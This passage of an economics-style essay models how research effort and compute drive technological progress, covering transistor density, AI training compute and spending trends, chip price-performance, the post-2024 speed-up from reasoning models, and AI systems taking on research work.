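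g(t) = g₀/(1 + β·g₀·t)

where g₀ is the growth rate when effort stopped growing. The growth rate falls to half its starting value when β·g₀·t reaches 1, which takes about 15 years. The table compares this with an industry that keeps expanding its research. Density starts at 1 in both cases.

| Years after effort stops growing | Growth rate of density | Density, constant effort | Density, growing effort |
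|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.26 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 15 | 33 |
| 15 | 0.17 | 38 | 190 |
| 30 | 0.12 | 310 | 36,000 |

Progress slows gradually, even though λ and β do not change. After five years, density is only about 20% below its old path. By year 15, density takes four years to double instead of two and is 80% below the old path.

A one-time increase in effort speeds up growth only temporarily. If the industry doubled its research overnight and effort then resumed its old growth, density would at first grow twice as fast, at 0.70 a year. The growth rate would gradually return to 0.35 because the technology would reach the harder problems sooner. In the long run, the industry would reach every level of density about ten years earlier than it otherwise would. This is a slow level jump, like the one that follows a large, lasting increase in production.

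### Why fast-growing inputs have faster effects

In a steady state β·g₀ equals λ·g_S, so the time it takes for progress to halve its pace after effort stops growing is

T = 1/(λ·g_S)

where g_S is the growth rate of effort before it stopped. T does not depend on how fast the technology was improving. For example, Erdil and colleagues report that US total factor productivity, the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain, grew by 1.41% a year between 1948 and 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15%. If λ is 1, its growth would take about 20 years to halve, not much longer than for transistors, which improved about 25 times as fast.

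This is because T depends on the ratio of accumulated past research to current research effort. When effort has grown at 0.067 a year for a long time, all past effort equals about 15 years of effort at the current level. If effort then stays constant, the stock takes another 15 years to double, and by then it is growing half as fast. If effort had instead grown at 1.0 a year, a 2.7-fold increase each year, the stock would equal only one year of current effort, and progress would slow to half its pace a year after effort stopped growing.

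When growth in effort slows but doesn't stop, adjustment is also faster if effort had been growing quickly. If its growth rate dropped by half, from 0.067 to 0.034 a year, g would take 12 years to cover half the distance to its new steady state. After a drop from 1.0 to 0.5, it would take about ten months. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) applies the same function to AI, with computing power as the research input, and for this reason puts the half-life of the adjustment at months.

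T also depends on λ, which is hard to measure. If λ were 0.5 for chips, β would have to be about 0.1 to fit the same history. The steady state would be identical, but the pace of progress would take 30 years to halve instead of 15. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects earlier estimates of λ that range from 0.10 to 0.85. Several of those studies used patents to measure ideas, so their exponents may not apply to transistor density, but λ = 1 looks high by comparison.

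### What counts as research effort

An OECD chapter explains that Bloom and colleagues divided research spending by scientists' wages to get an effective number of researchers. A company that spends $300 million a year when a scientist earns $100,000 has 3,000 effective researchers, even if it employs only 2,000 and spends the rest on equipment. If its budget and scientists' wages both double, the effective number stays the same.

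Dividing by wages should also adjust for talent, since less able researchers ought to earn less and so add less to the total. Guzey and colleagues doubt that pay tracks ability closely enough. They point out that Steve Wozniak, who later co-founded Apple, earned $25,000 a year as an engineer at Hewlett-Packard in 1976, only about a fifth more than the average man with a four-year degree.

They also question how much of the research spending was related to transistor density. The 18-fold figure includes all research by the main chip firms. A narrower measure by Bloom and colleagues, which leaves out research unrelated to semiconductors, rose only eightfold. Guzey and colleagues then add three hypothetical adjustments. The first assumes that firms now divide their semiconductor research among twice as many uses, such as sensors and solar cells. The second assumes that the average researcher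 is somewhat less talented than in the 1970s and therefore has a quarter as many ideas. The third assumes that the firms have become older and more bureaucratic, which makes it twice as hard for researchers to produce ideas and get them into production. With all three adjustments, effective effort would have fallen by half and β would be negative, meaning that progress became easier as chips advanced. The table shows what the other measures imply if λ is 1.

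| Measure of effort | Rise, 1971–2014 | Growth per year | λ/β | Years to halve the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All research by the main firms | 18-fold | 0.067 | 5.2 | 15 |
| Semiconductor research only | 8-fold | 0.048 | 7.2 | 21 |
| Adjusted for more uses | 4-fold | 0.032 | 11 | 31 |
| Also adjusted for talent | None | 0 | No finite value | Never |

If research effort has grown less, each doubling of effort appears more productive, and progress would last longer without further growth in effort. In the bottom row, β is zero and constant effort sustains constant progress.

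The last row is not very plausible. Guzey and colleagues consider it extremely unlikely that the effort needed to double density stayed constant, and offer the calculation only to show how fragile the 18-fold figure is. Bloom and colleagues ask in their reply whether anyone believes that as many researchers of constant quality worked on Moore's law in 1975 as in 2005. The evidence that effort increased is strong, but the size of the increase is uncertain by a factor of at least two.

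Leaving out an input can cause a larger error. Suppose progress depends equally on researchers, whose number grows at 0.05 a year, and on laboratory equipment, which grows at 0.15. Their combined growth is the average, 0.10. An analyst who counts only researchers will estimate returns at twice their true value. If the equipment then stops growing, combined growth drops to 0.025 and progress eventually slows by three-quarters, but the analyst will expect no change.

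Estimates of the returns to research effort also depend on how the field is defined. Erdil and colleagues give the example of computer chess, where effort could mean the people working on the best chess programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. In a new field, the narrow group usually grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing, so counting only that group gives a lower estimate of returns. Research in neighbouring fields can also contribute, as the chip industry's work on polysilicon did for solar modules.

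### Whether more effort caused the progress

Even a perfect measure of effort would not solve the problem that made Wright's law hard to test. If technology and research effort both grow exponentially, the data can be used to estimate only the ratio of their growth rates, not to separate λ from β or to determine whether effort matters at all. Successful industries also have more money for research, so progress may cause some of the growth in effort.

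Erdil and colleagues demonstrate the problem using Bloom and colleagues' data on US productivity. Productivity and research effort have a correlation of 0.974, so the 66 years of data are about as informative for separating the exponents λ and β as three independent observations. Their best estimate of λ is 1.33, with a standard error of about 0.8, and they cannot reject the hypothesis that it is zero. If λ is well above zero, λ/β is about 0.25, reasonably close to the 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues found. But the data provide little evidence that effort drives productivity in the first place.

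Productivity is also a poor measure of technology. Guzey and colleagues note that it fell by about 2% in the United States between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. Transistor density is a much better measure, but it grew so steadily that λ can't be estimated from it either. The 15-year estimate therefore rests on the assumption that research caused the progress. That assumption is easier to accept for chips than for the whole economy, because transistors do not shrink unless somebody works out how to make them smaller.

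Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, used 45 years of data on American firms to look for where research productivity falls. They split the path from research to growth into two steps. They found no general decline in the first step, from research to patents, and the average number of patents per unit of research rose. The relationship in the second step, from patents to labour productivity, was fairly steady. The growth that remained after they accounted for patents did decline.

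In the terms used for production, this looks more like a shrinking exogenous trend than falling returns to research. But patents are an imperfect count of ideas, because changes in patent law can affect how many patents firms file, and a patent today may represent a smaller advance than one from the 1980s. The study also measures the growth of whole firms, which depends on much more than technology, so it does not overturn the finding that chipmakers needed far more research to keep Moore's law going.

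## The growth of AI compute and spending

Research effort is hard to count, but outsiders can estimate one input to AI fairly well, which is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For the leading language models, it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In natural logarithms, that is 1.6 a year, compared with at most about 0.45 for experience with solar modules in the periods discussed earlier. About three-quarters of the growth came from developers paying for more hardware and using it for longer, and the rest from cheaper computation.

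### How fast training compute has grown

The best-known early estimate of training compute is OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). Where they could, OpenAI's researchers counted the operations for each training example and multiplied by the number of examples. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, usually assuming that the chips ran at a third of their theoretical speed. For AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, the two methods gave 4.7 × 10^17 and 5.0 × 10^17 operations. The researchers aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough to measure a 300,000-fold increase.

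Between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, the compute used in the largest AI training runs followed a fitted trend that doubled every 3.4 months. From 1959 to 2012, compute had doubled only about every two years, so the trend bent sharply around 2012. OpenAI attributes the faster growth mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them.

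| Period | Systems | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–2012 | OpenAI's selection | 2 years | 1.4-fold |
| 2012–2018 | OpenAI's selection | 3.4 months | 11.5-fold |
| 2012–2022 | A larger dataset | 5.7 months | 4.3-fold |
| Since 2020 | Leading language models | 5.2 months | 5-fold |

The third row comes from researchers who later collected data on more systems and divided the history of machine learning into three eras. The last row comes from *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026.

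The table's apparent second bend, where growth slows by more than half after about 2018, is doubtful. AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master used most of their compute to simulate games. Epoch AI found that including them makes growth look faster before their release and slower afterwards, and it excludes both from its trend. It still suspects some real slowdown, because runs beyond about 10^22 operations required large dedicated clusters, but it is not confident in that explanation.

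One system can make growth in training compute appear to slow. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Compute grew more than tenfold a year between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, and less than threefold a year between AlphaGo Zero and Grok 4. But the average from AlexNet to Grok 4 is fivefold a year. AlphaGo Zero used about 80 times as much compute as that average rate implies, much as the solar module price in 2006 was above its experience curve.

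Nobody outside the companies knows whether the fivefold trend still holds. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), data on closed models have been limited since early 2025, and there may be no reliable estimate for any of the leading closed models of 2026. The trend in training compute could already have bent without the change appearing in these figures.

Developers' total computing power is better documented. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. But this total includes chips used to answer customers' questions, and the share used for research and training was smaller in 2025 than in 2024. If that share fell from 70% to 50%, for example, compute for research and training would have grown 3.2-fold in 2025, while the total grew 4.5-fold. Even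 compute for research and training only roughly indicates the size of the largest training run, since OpenAI used most of it for experiments in 2024.

### The AI Impacts reply

OpenAI presented its finding as a reason to prepare for systems "far outside today's capabilities", and its co-founder Greg Brockman used it to argue that human-level AI might be near. In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a guest post for the research group AI Impacts that he revised in 2019, Garfinkel argued that the same finding could just as easily be bad news for progress.

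People already had a rough idea of how good AI systems were, so if compute had grown faster than they thought, each doubling must have contributed less. In the notation used for production, m is given, so a larger r means a smaller b. Suppose some measure of AI ability improves at 0.70 a year, and an observer believes that compute doubles every two years, a growth rate of 0.35. The implied exponent is then 2. If compute actually doubles every 3.4 months, its growth rate is 2.45 and the exponent is only 0.29. If compute growth later drops to 0.35, the observer should expect progress of 0.10 a year, rather than the 0.70 implied by the original exponent.

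Garfinkel's other main point was that faster growth is harder to sustain. He relied on Carey's argument in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (2018) that experiments growing at this pace would soon become unaffordable. If compute was a main driver of progress, progress would therefore slow fairly soon, and AI would be less advanced by then than people expected.

Garfinkel considered this pessimistic reading the default because it is how people interpret rising inputs elsewhere. For example, "Eroom's law" (Moore spelled backwards) is the observation that progress in developing new drugs has been no more than steady despite exponentially growing research budgets. People don't take those budgets as a sign that drug development will soon speed up. He argued that anyone who reads AI's rising inputs differently should explain why.

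One possible reason Garfinkel considered is that if human-level AI needs a fixed amount of compute, perhaps comparable to what the brain uses, faster growth would reach that amount sooner, say in five years instead of ten. But this argument requires estimating the amount, showing that developers could reach it before growth hit its limits, and showing that having the compute would be nearly enough to build human-level AI. Garfinkel doubted that anyone could do all of this convincingly. He also pointed out that OpenAI had tracked only the best-funded projects, whose compute matters less if progress depends on how much a typical talented researcher can use.

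The claim about returns is simple arithmetic and holds as long as the estimate of progress stays the same. It also works in reverse, so the implied return to each doubling rose by about two-thirds when the larger dataset lowered the growth rate for the decade from 2.45 to 1.46 a year.

The claim about sustainability has held up less well. Growth of tenfold a year did not last, if it was ever typical. At that pace, the largest run in mid-2025 would have used more than 50 million times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, whereas Grok 4 used about 3,000 times as much. But fivefold annual growth continued for years because developers kept raising their budgets. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also saw early signs that growth in the largest runs was slowing as returns to larger budgets diminished. In its example, raising the budget from $10 million to $100 million increases the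 share of AI-written programs that pass their tests from 65% to 75%, and raising it to $1 billion increases the share only to 80%. Yet record pass rates were already above 80%, because users had found better ways to apply the models.

### Spending, cheaper computation and longer runs

Compute is an input to AI, but it is also the product of other inputs:

training compute = H·p·L

Here H is the value of the hardware a developer uses at once, p is the number of operations per second that a dollar of hardware provides, and L is the length of the training run. The logarithmic growth rate of compute is the sum of those of H, p and L. Epoch AI's dashboard gives fivefold annual growth for compute and 49% for p, and Epoch AI estimates that runs have become 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. Subtracting the logarithmic growth rates of p and L from that of compute gives the growth rate of H.

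| Component | Growth per year | Logarithmic rate | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of hardware in use (H) | 2.4-fold | 0.87 | 54% |
| Performance per dollar (p) | 1.49-fold | 0.40 | 25% |
| Length of run (L) | 1.4-fold | 0.34 | 21% |
| Training compute | 5-fold | 1.61 | 100% |

The split is approximate because the figure for p covers only the years since 2023. The first row also includes the effect of anything the formula leaves out, such as any gains developers may have made in keeping their chips busy. In the 22 models for which Epoch AI has data, the share of the chips' theoretical speed that developers achieved rose by about 10% a year. Accounting for that rise would reduce the growth of H to 2.2-fold.

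A training run costs more if it uses more hardware or takes longer, so its cost should grow with H times L, or 3.4-fold a year. This is close to Epoch's separate estimate that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year.

The result changes somewhat if we count chips instead of dollars. For models since 2018, Epoch attributes the growth in training compute to annual increases of 69% in the number of chips, 53% in the length of training runs and 41% in chip speed. But the faster chips cost more, so part of what looks like better hardware is more spending. Run length is the component most certain to stop growing, since Epoch expects runs of more than about nine months to be uneconomic.

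It is hard to say whether the trend in spending itself has bent. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* found that the cost of large training runs grew only about 1.6-fold a year between late 2015 and 2022, while the cost for all systems since 2009 grew 3.1-fold a year. Martens (2024), in *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth*, cites growth of 2.4- to 2.6-fold a year for 2016 to 2023. These rates are all below the current 3.5-fold, which suggests that spending growth has sped up, but each estimate comes from a different selection of models.

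### The surge of 2023

The trend in AI chip sales bent more clearly. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. The 2023 surge followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 chip.

Epoch AI also publishes quarterly spending and performance per dollar for each type of chip through 2025. Adding these up shows where the bend came from. All figures are yearly rates in constant dollars.

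| Period | Spending on chips | Performance per dollar | Computing power sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| First to last quarter of 2023 | 6.6-fold | −3% | 6.4-fold |
| Last quarter of 2023 to last quarter of 2025 | 2.0-fold | +61% | 3.2-fold |

The slowdown came entirely from spending, whose logarithmic growth rate fell by 1.2. Performance per dollar began to improve much faster, which offset about two-fifths of that drop. The baseline covers only three quarters, however, and a surge from almost nothing was very unlikely to last. The 3.2-fold growth is higher than Epoch's 2.5-fold partly because Epoch's trend includes 2026.

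Epoch finds some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant. The timing of new products could explain the apparent slowdown, because Nvidia had reported no sales of its next generation of chips, Rubin, by the end of July 2026. New chips can change a quarter's total considerably. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

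### Spending up to the end of 2026

Most of the money comes from a few very large companies. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, often called hyperscalers, build most of the data centres that AI developers use. Epoch AI estimates that their capital spending is growing by about 70% a year. It reached $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) gave an expected total of nearly $700 billion for the full year, and *The Epoch Brief* projects over $1 trillion for 2027. Some of this money goes to power contracts, leases and the upkeep of existing systems rather than to computing power.

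A one-gigawatt data centre, which uses about as much power as a million American homes, costs $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. In June 2026 Epoch expected the five companies' capital spending to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. Beyond that point they must borrow, raise money from shareholders or draw on savings to keep expanding at the same rate.

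Individual clusters have grown even faster than total spending. Human Progress quotes Pilz and colleagues' 2025 study of over 500 AI supercomputers built since 2019. The performance of the leading ones grew 2.5-fold a year, while their hardware cost and power needs doubled every year. If these trends continued, the largest in 2030 would need 9 gigawatts and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Epoch AI reports that the record for a single data centre has doubled every seven months (3.3-fold a year) since August 2024. This faster growth might be a bend in the trend, but a data centre can contain several supercomputers, and only a handful of sites have held the record.

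The developers' own budgets are also growing quickly. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

Some of that growth comes from developers taking a larger share of the world's chips. In 2025 OpenAI's computing power grew more than fourfold, while the world's total roughly tripled. A developer whose compute quadruples each year while the total triples gets about a fifth of its growth, measured in logarithms, from its rising share. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. At these growth rates their share would double in about two and a half years, so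 this source of growth cannot last long.

### Whether AI chips follow an experience curve

Chips account for only a quarter of the growth in training compute, but they are the part to which Wright's law most naturally applies. ARK Invest, an American investment firm, has fitted an experience curve to them. It measured each chip's performance relative to Nvidia's K80 from 2014, and estimated production and unit costs from industry figures, product documents and Nvidia's accounts. The curve is weak evidence because it comes from an investor and relies on estimated costs.

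Epoch's figures allow a rough estimate of the learning rate for computing power. If the price falls at a logarithmic rate of 0.40 a year while the total computing power ever sold triples each year, as it did in 2025, Sahal's identity gives an exponent of 0.36, or a learning rate of 22%. This is close to Wright's figure but, as with batteries, it depends on the unit of experience. If chips become 41% faster each year, the total number sold grows more slowly than their total computing power, and the learning rate per doubling of chips is 31%.

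The record is also too short to estimate a learning rate reliably. Performance per dollar rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. If experience had tripled every year throughout, the learning rate would have been 4% in the first period and 35% in the second. Neither rate is good evidence about learning, because buyers buy a new design every couple of years and prices hardly move in between. An H100, for example, cost about $30,000 in 2023 and $26,000 in 2025.

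Over a longer period, the apparent bend of 2024 mostly disappears. Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but is about 200 times as fast. Performance per dollar therefore rose 37-fold, or 49% a year over nine years, the same as Epoch's average since 2023. Martens cites a somewhat slower earlier trend, with the cost of computation halving every 2.1 to 2.5 years between 2016 and 2022.

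Much of this improvement may have little to do with experience in making AI chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) attributes it partly to rising transistor density, which also improves phones and computers, and partly to specialised design. For example, designing chips to calculate with shorter, less precise numbers raised performance per dollar by up to a factor of ten. This gain is a jump in level, because there is a limit to how short the numbers can get. Epoch's index excludes most of the gain by multiplying operations per second by the length of the numbers.

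*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) points out that the gains have generally come with higher prices and greater energy use, which was not the case for ordinary processors in the heyday of Moore's law. A price per operation that leaves out electricity and cooling therefore somewhat overstates the saving. But peak speed leaves out improvements in memory and in the connections between chips. Epoch estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while ordinary computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

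Profit margins make these prices harder to interpret than those of solar modules. Epoch uses market prices for Nvidia's chips, which include a large margin, but values Google's TPUs at roughly what Google pays its manufacturing partners. On this basis, a dollar buys 2.5 times as much performance when spent on one recent TPU as on Nvidia's GB300. Moving a tenth of late-2025 spending from the GB300 to that TPU would raise average performance per dollar by about 15% without any chip becoming better or cheaper to make.

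Shortages have the opposite effect. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* describes demand for tokens, the pieces of text that language models process, as growing much faster than supply. In the first months of 2026, the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30%. This increase cancels about eight months of progress at 49% a year for developers that rent their chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do. Epoch's index would not show the increase, because it uses purchase prices and keeps most of them fixed after a chip's launch. Memory now makes up 63% of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52% in early 2024, so a memory shortage can raise chip prices much as a polysilicon shortage once raised solar module prices.

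### Better models pay for more compute

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes a feedback loop in which developers buy compute to build better models, and revenue from those models pays for more compute. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $6.5 billion at the start of 2025 to $30 billion a year later and $105 billion by August 2026. You and Bye suggest that the latest acceleration came from AI agents that write software, which became much more useful in late 2025. If so, progress in AI caused some of the spending in 2026.

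Nordhaus's two equations also fit this loop if m is the rate at which models improve and g is the growth rate of compute:

m = a + b·g

g = d + e·m

The exogenous trend a now includes better algorithms, b is the return to compute, d is how fast compute would grow without progress, and e is how strongly progress attracts more compute. Suppose a and b are both 0.2, while d and e are both 1. Models then improve at 0.50 a year and compute grows at 1.50. If better algorithms raise a to 0.4, models improve at 0.75 and compute grows at 1.75. Although both trends bend upward together, the extra compute accounts for only 0.05 of the 0.25 increase in the pace of progress.

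Developers buy compute in advance, so which came first does not settle the matter. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for hardware and data centres that Anthropic will use. Anthropic announced the plan in November 2025, when its yearly revenue was below $9 billion, and lenders assembled much of the money before revenue rose sharply. Past revenue could not have paid for the plan, since even on optimistic projections that Epoch AI cites, Anthropic expected to lose $5.2 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.5 billion.

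Lenders still cared about future revenue. Broadcom, which earns money from the TPUs, guaranteed most of the hardware loans. Lenders charged 5.75% interest on the guaranteed part and 8.5% on the rest, which is also repaid last if Anthropic defaults. Investment that responds to expected progress can rise before the progress arrives, even if the progress would have happened without that investment.

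Much of the compute has no direct effect on model quality. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers. When sales rise, a developer needs more chips to answer more requests, so total compute would grow with revenue even if larger training runs did not improve models.

A change in compute unrelated to the quality of models would be better evidence, as military orders were for wartime factories. Supply problems might provide such a change. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor, limited the output of AI chips in 2025. If such a shortage held back some developers more than others for reasons unrelated to their models, comparing what they built afterwards would help show how much the missing compute mattered.

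## Why AI progress sped up after 2024

Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with no clear change of pace around 2024. Yet on several measures the models began to improve faster around then. The most likely cause is the arrival of reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. These models seem to get more out of each unit of training compute, and they also gave developers ways to use compute that they had barely tried before. At one company, Anthropic, progress may have sped up again since late 2025, partly because AI systems now do much of the research.

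### How large the bend is

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. Epoch AI reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The data go back to December 2021 but are very uncertain before 2023, so the earlier figure is less reliable.

METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, instead measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Epoch AI has also tracked how fast the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls.

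| Measure | Longer record | Recent pace |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on Epoch's index | 8 points a year before April 2024 | 15 points a year since April 2024 |
| Time horizon | Doubling every 196 days since 2019 | Doubling every 89 days since 2024 |
| Price of a fixed benchmark score | 50-fold fall a year | 200-fold fall a year since January 2024 |

Only the first row compares two separate periods. In the other two, the longer record includes the recent years.

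Most of the apparent doubling in the pace of time horizon growth depends on including the years before 2023 in the baseline. Doubling every 89 days is 2.2 times as fast as doubling every 196 days, but only about 45% faster than doubling every 129 days, which is the trend since 2023 according to Globaia, a website that compiles data on AI. Epoch AI similarly finds a 40% acceleration in time horizons, starting in October 2024.

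The price trend sped up by about a third, measured in logarithms. Hardware performance per dollar improves by about 49% a year, which on that scale accounts for only a tenth of a 50-fold fall in price. The rest must come from smaller models that match older, larger ones, more efficient software and thinner profit margins. Epoch's figures are prices per token, and a reasoning model may use many more tokens than an ordinary one. If the price per token falls 50-fold but the new model needs ten times as many tokens, the cost of a task falls only fivefold.

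### Limits of the measures

Part of the speed-up in time horizons came from a change in the test. In January 2026, METR revised its set of tasks and re-estimated the models' time horizons. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. These changes made the trend steeper. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, or about tenfold growth a year. With the new tasks, it is 89 days, or about seventeenfold growth a year. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones and so reflect a slightly different trend.

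The tasks are now too easy to show what happened next. By April 2026 the longest time horizon was roughly 17 hours, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. If the horizon kept doubling every 129 days, it would have passed 60 hours by December.

Epoch's index has no such ceiling, because Epoch can add harder benchmarks, but its scale has no natural unit. Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the distances between other models depend on a statistical model of how hard each benchmark is. *General capability*, a post on the difficulty of measuring AI progress, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. If a point represents less improvement at the top of the scale than at the bottom, steady progress can look like acceleration.

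One objection in the same post is that benchmarks depend on the models they test. People write new tests around tasks that current models can almost do, and developers train on similar tasks. The index and the time horizon could therefore share a bias. Still, a distorted scale alone would not explain why reasoning models improve faster than other models scored on the same tests.

The most recent scores suggest the faster pace has continued. According to Globaia, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026. A gain of 14 points a year from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 would have given about 168. The extra six points equal about five months of progress at that rate, but they come from a single model, and Epoch's scores can shift by a few points whenever it refits the index.

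### Reasoning models

OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Since then the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning, according to Epoch AI.

To test for a bend more generally, Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted held-out data. The index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and a combined mathematics score showed strong evidence of a speed-up since 2023, while the fourth measure did not. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models brought both a one-time jump in level and a bend in the trend, improving two to three times as fast as the other models.

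The bend in the index comes in April 2024, five months before OpenAI released o1-preview. A one-time jump in the index could explain the gap. When an analyst fits two straight lines that must meet, an upward jump moves the meeting point earlier. With slopes of 8 and 15 points a year, a jump of 3 points would move it by 3/(15 − 8) years, or about five months. Progress may also have begun to speed up before reasoning models, but the index is too noisy to date a bend to the month. Epoch AI notes that its method for detecting accelerations assumes a single break, whereas real accelerations may be more gradual.

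If training compute is the input, the speedup with reasoning models looks like a rise in returns. Fivefold growth a year is about 2.3 doublings. At 6 points of progress a year, each doubling corresponds to 2.6 points, and at 14 points a year, it corresponds to 6. Both figures include progress that came from better algorithms. For returns to have stayed at 2.6 points per doubling, training compute would have had to grow about 43-fold a year, which it certainly did not.

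Some other inputs may have started growing faster, however. A reasoning model learns largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for solving problems. It also uses more compute each time it answers a question. Both kinds of compute started from a low level and grew quickly after 2024. The speedup looks like higher returns if we count total training compute, but like faster input growth if we count only compute for reinforcement learning. The measured return depends on which input is counted, as it does with cells and kilowatt-hours in the battery industry.

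### Why one input series is not enough

Total training compute can be a misleading guide to a model's capability. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, was more capable than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, but Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably took less compute to train. OpenAI seems to have started from a smaller model and put more effort into the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning.

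A made-up example shows how this can happen. A developer trains its first model with 100 units of compute for pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, and 1 unit for reinforcement learning. Its second model uses 50 units for pretraining and 20 for reinforcement learning, so total training compute falls from 101 units to 70. Suppose each doubling of pretraining compute adds 2.5 points and each doubling of reinforcement learning compute adds 2. The second model then loses 2.5 points from less pretraining and gains 8.6 from more reinforcement learning, for a net gain of about 6.

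An input that starts small can grow very fast for a while without using much of the budget. The developer in the example could increase reinforcement learning 20-fold again, but that would take 400 units, about four times the total compute of the first model. After that, reinforcement learning could grow only about as fast as the developer's whole budget. If this happened after 2024, part of the speedup was bound to be temporary, even if the return to each doubling never changes.

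Training compute does not include the compute a model uses to answer questions. A model that writes 10,000 tokens before it answers uses roughly 20 times as much compute as one that writes 500, although both may have taken the same amount to train. To separate the effect of better training from that of longer thinking, a tester would have to compare models that use the same amount of compute per answer.

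Experiments are another neglected input. They took up most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, just after the surge in chip sales. More experiments could have led to better training methods, and the resulting gains would look like higher returns to training compute. The timing fits this explanation, but nobody has published a long time series of experiment compute that could confirm it.

Data may have mattered in a similar way. Reinforcement learning works best on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming, so it benefits from a large supply of them. There is no good public record of how fast that supply grew. Benchmarks also consist mostly of problems with checkable answers, so they may exaggerate how much reasoning models improved at other work.

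### Steady gains from exponential growth

Researchers have found that a language model's error falls roughly as a power of the compute used to train it. These scaling laws have the same form as Wright's law:

E = K·C^(−α)

where E is the error in predicting text, C is training compute and K is a constant. With an exponent α of 0.05, which is about what early studies found, cutting the error by 10% takes about eight times as much compute. Halving it takes about a million times as much.

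The philosopher Toby Ord has stressed that steady yearly improvement can make a technology look healthy even when each gain takes far more compute than the last. If compute must grow fivefold each year, the tenth year's gain takes about two million times as much compute as the first year's. Ord makes the same point about reasoning models. Charts of their scores usually show compute on a logarithmic axis, so a straight, rising line means that each equal gain takes a fixed multiple of the compute needed for the one before.

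Longer thinking also adds to the cost of every answer, whereas a developer pays for training only once, however many people use the model. If a gain in accuracy takes ten times as many tokens, each answer costs ten times as much until computation becomes cheaper.

Ord's argument does not show that returns are falling. The cost of progress in transistors also grew enormously, while the return to each doubling of effort may have stayed the same. But if the faster pace since 2024 came from faster input growth, it will be especially expensive to sustain. Even with higher returns, sustaining that pace would still take exponentially growing compute.

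### AI systems as researchers

The other fast-growing input is AI labour. Anthropic divided the work of building its models into 378 kinds of task and rated each month how much of that work its model Claude did. Globaia reports that the share of work Claude "leads", meaning it does most of a task and a person approves the result, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Claude did none of the work entirely on its own.

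Anthropic based these ratings on Claude's own judgement, which is a weakness, but it also compared them with ratings from its staff. Claude's ratings matched the staff ratings exactly 59% of the time, while two staff members rating the same task matched only 35% of the time.

Claude can lead a quarter of the work without speeding up the whole by much. If Claude did that quarter instantly and the rest took as long as before, the company would get a third more done. The actual gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or smaller, because people have to check the results.

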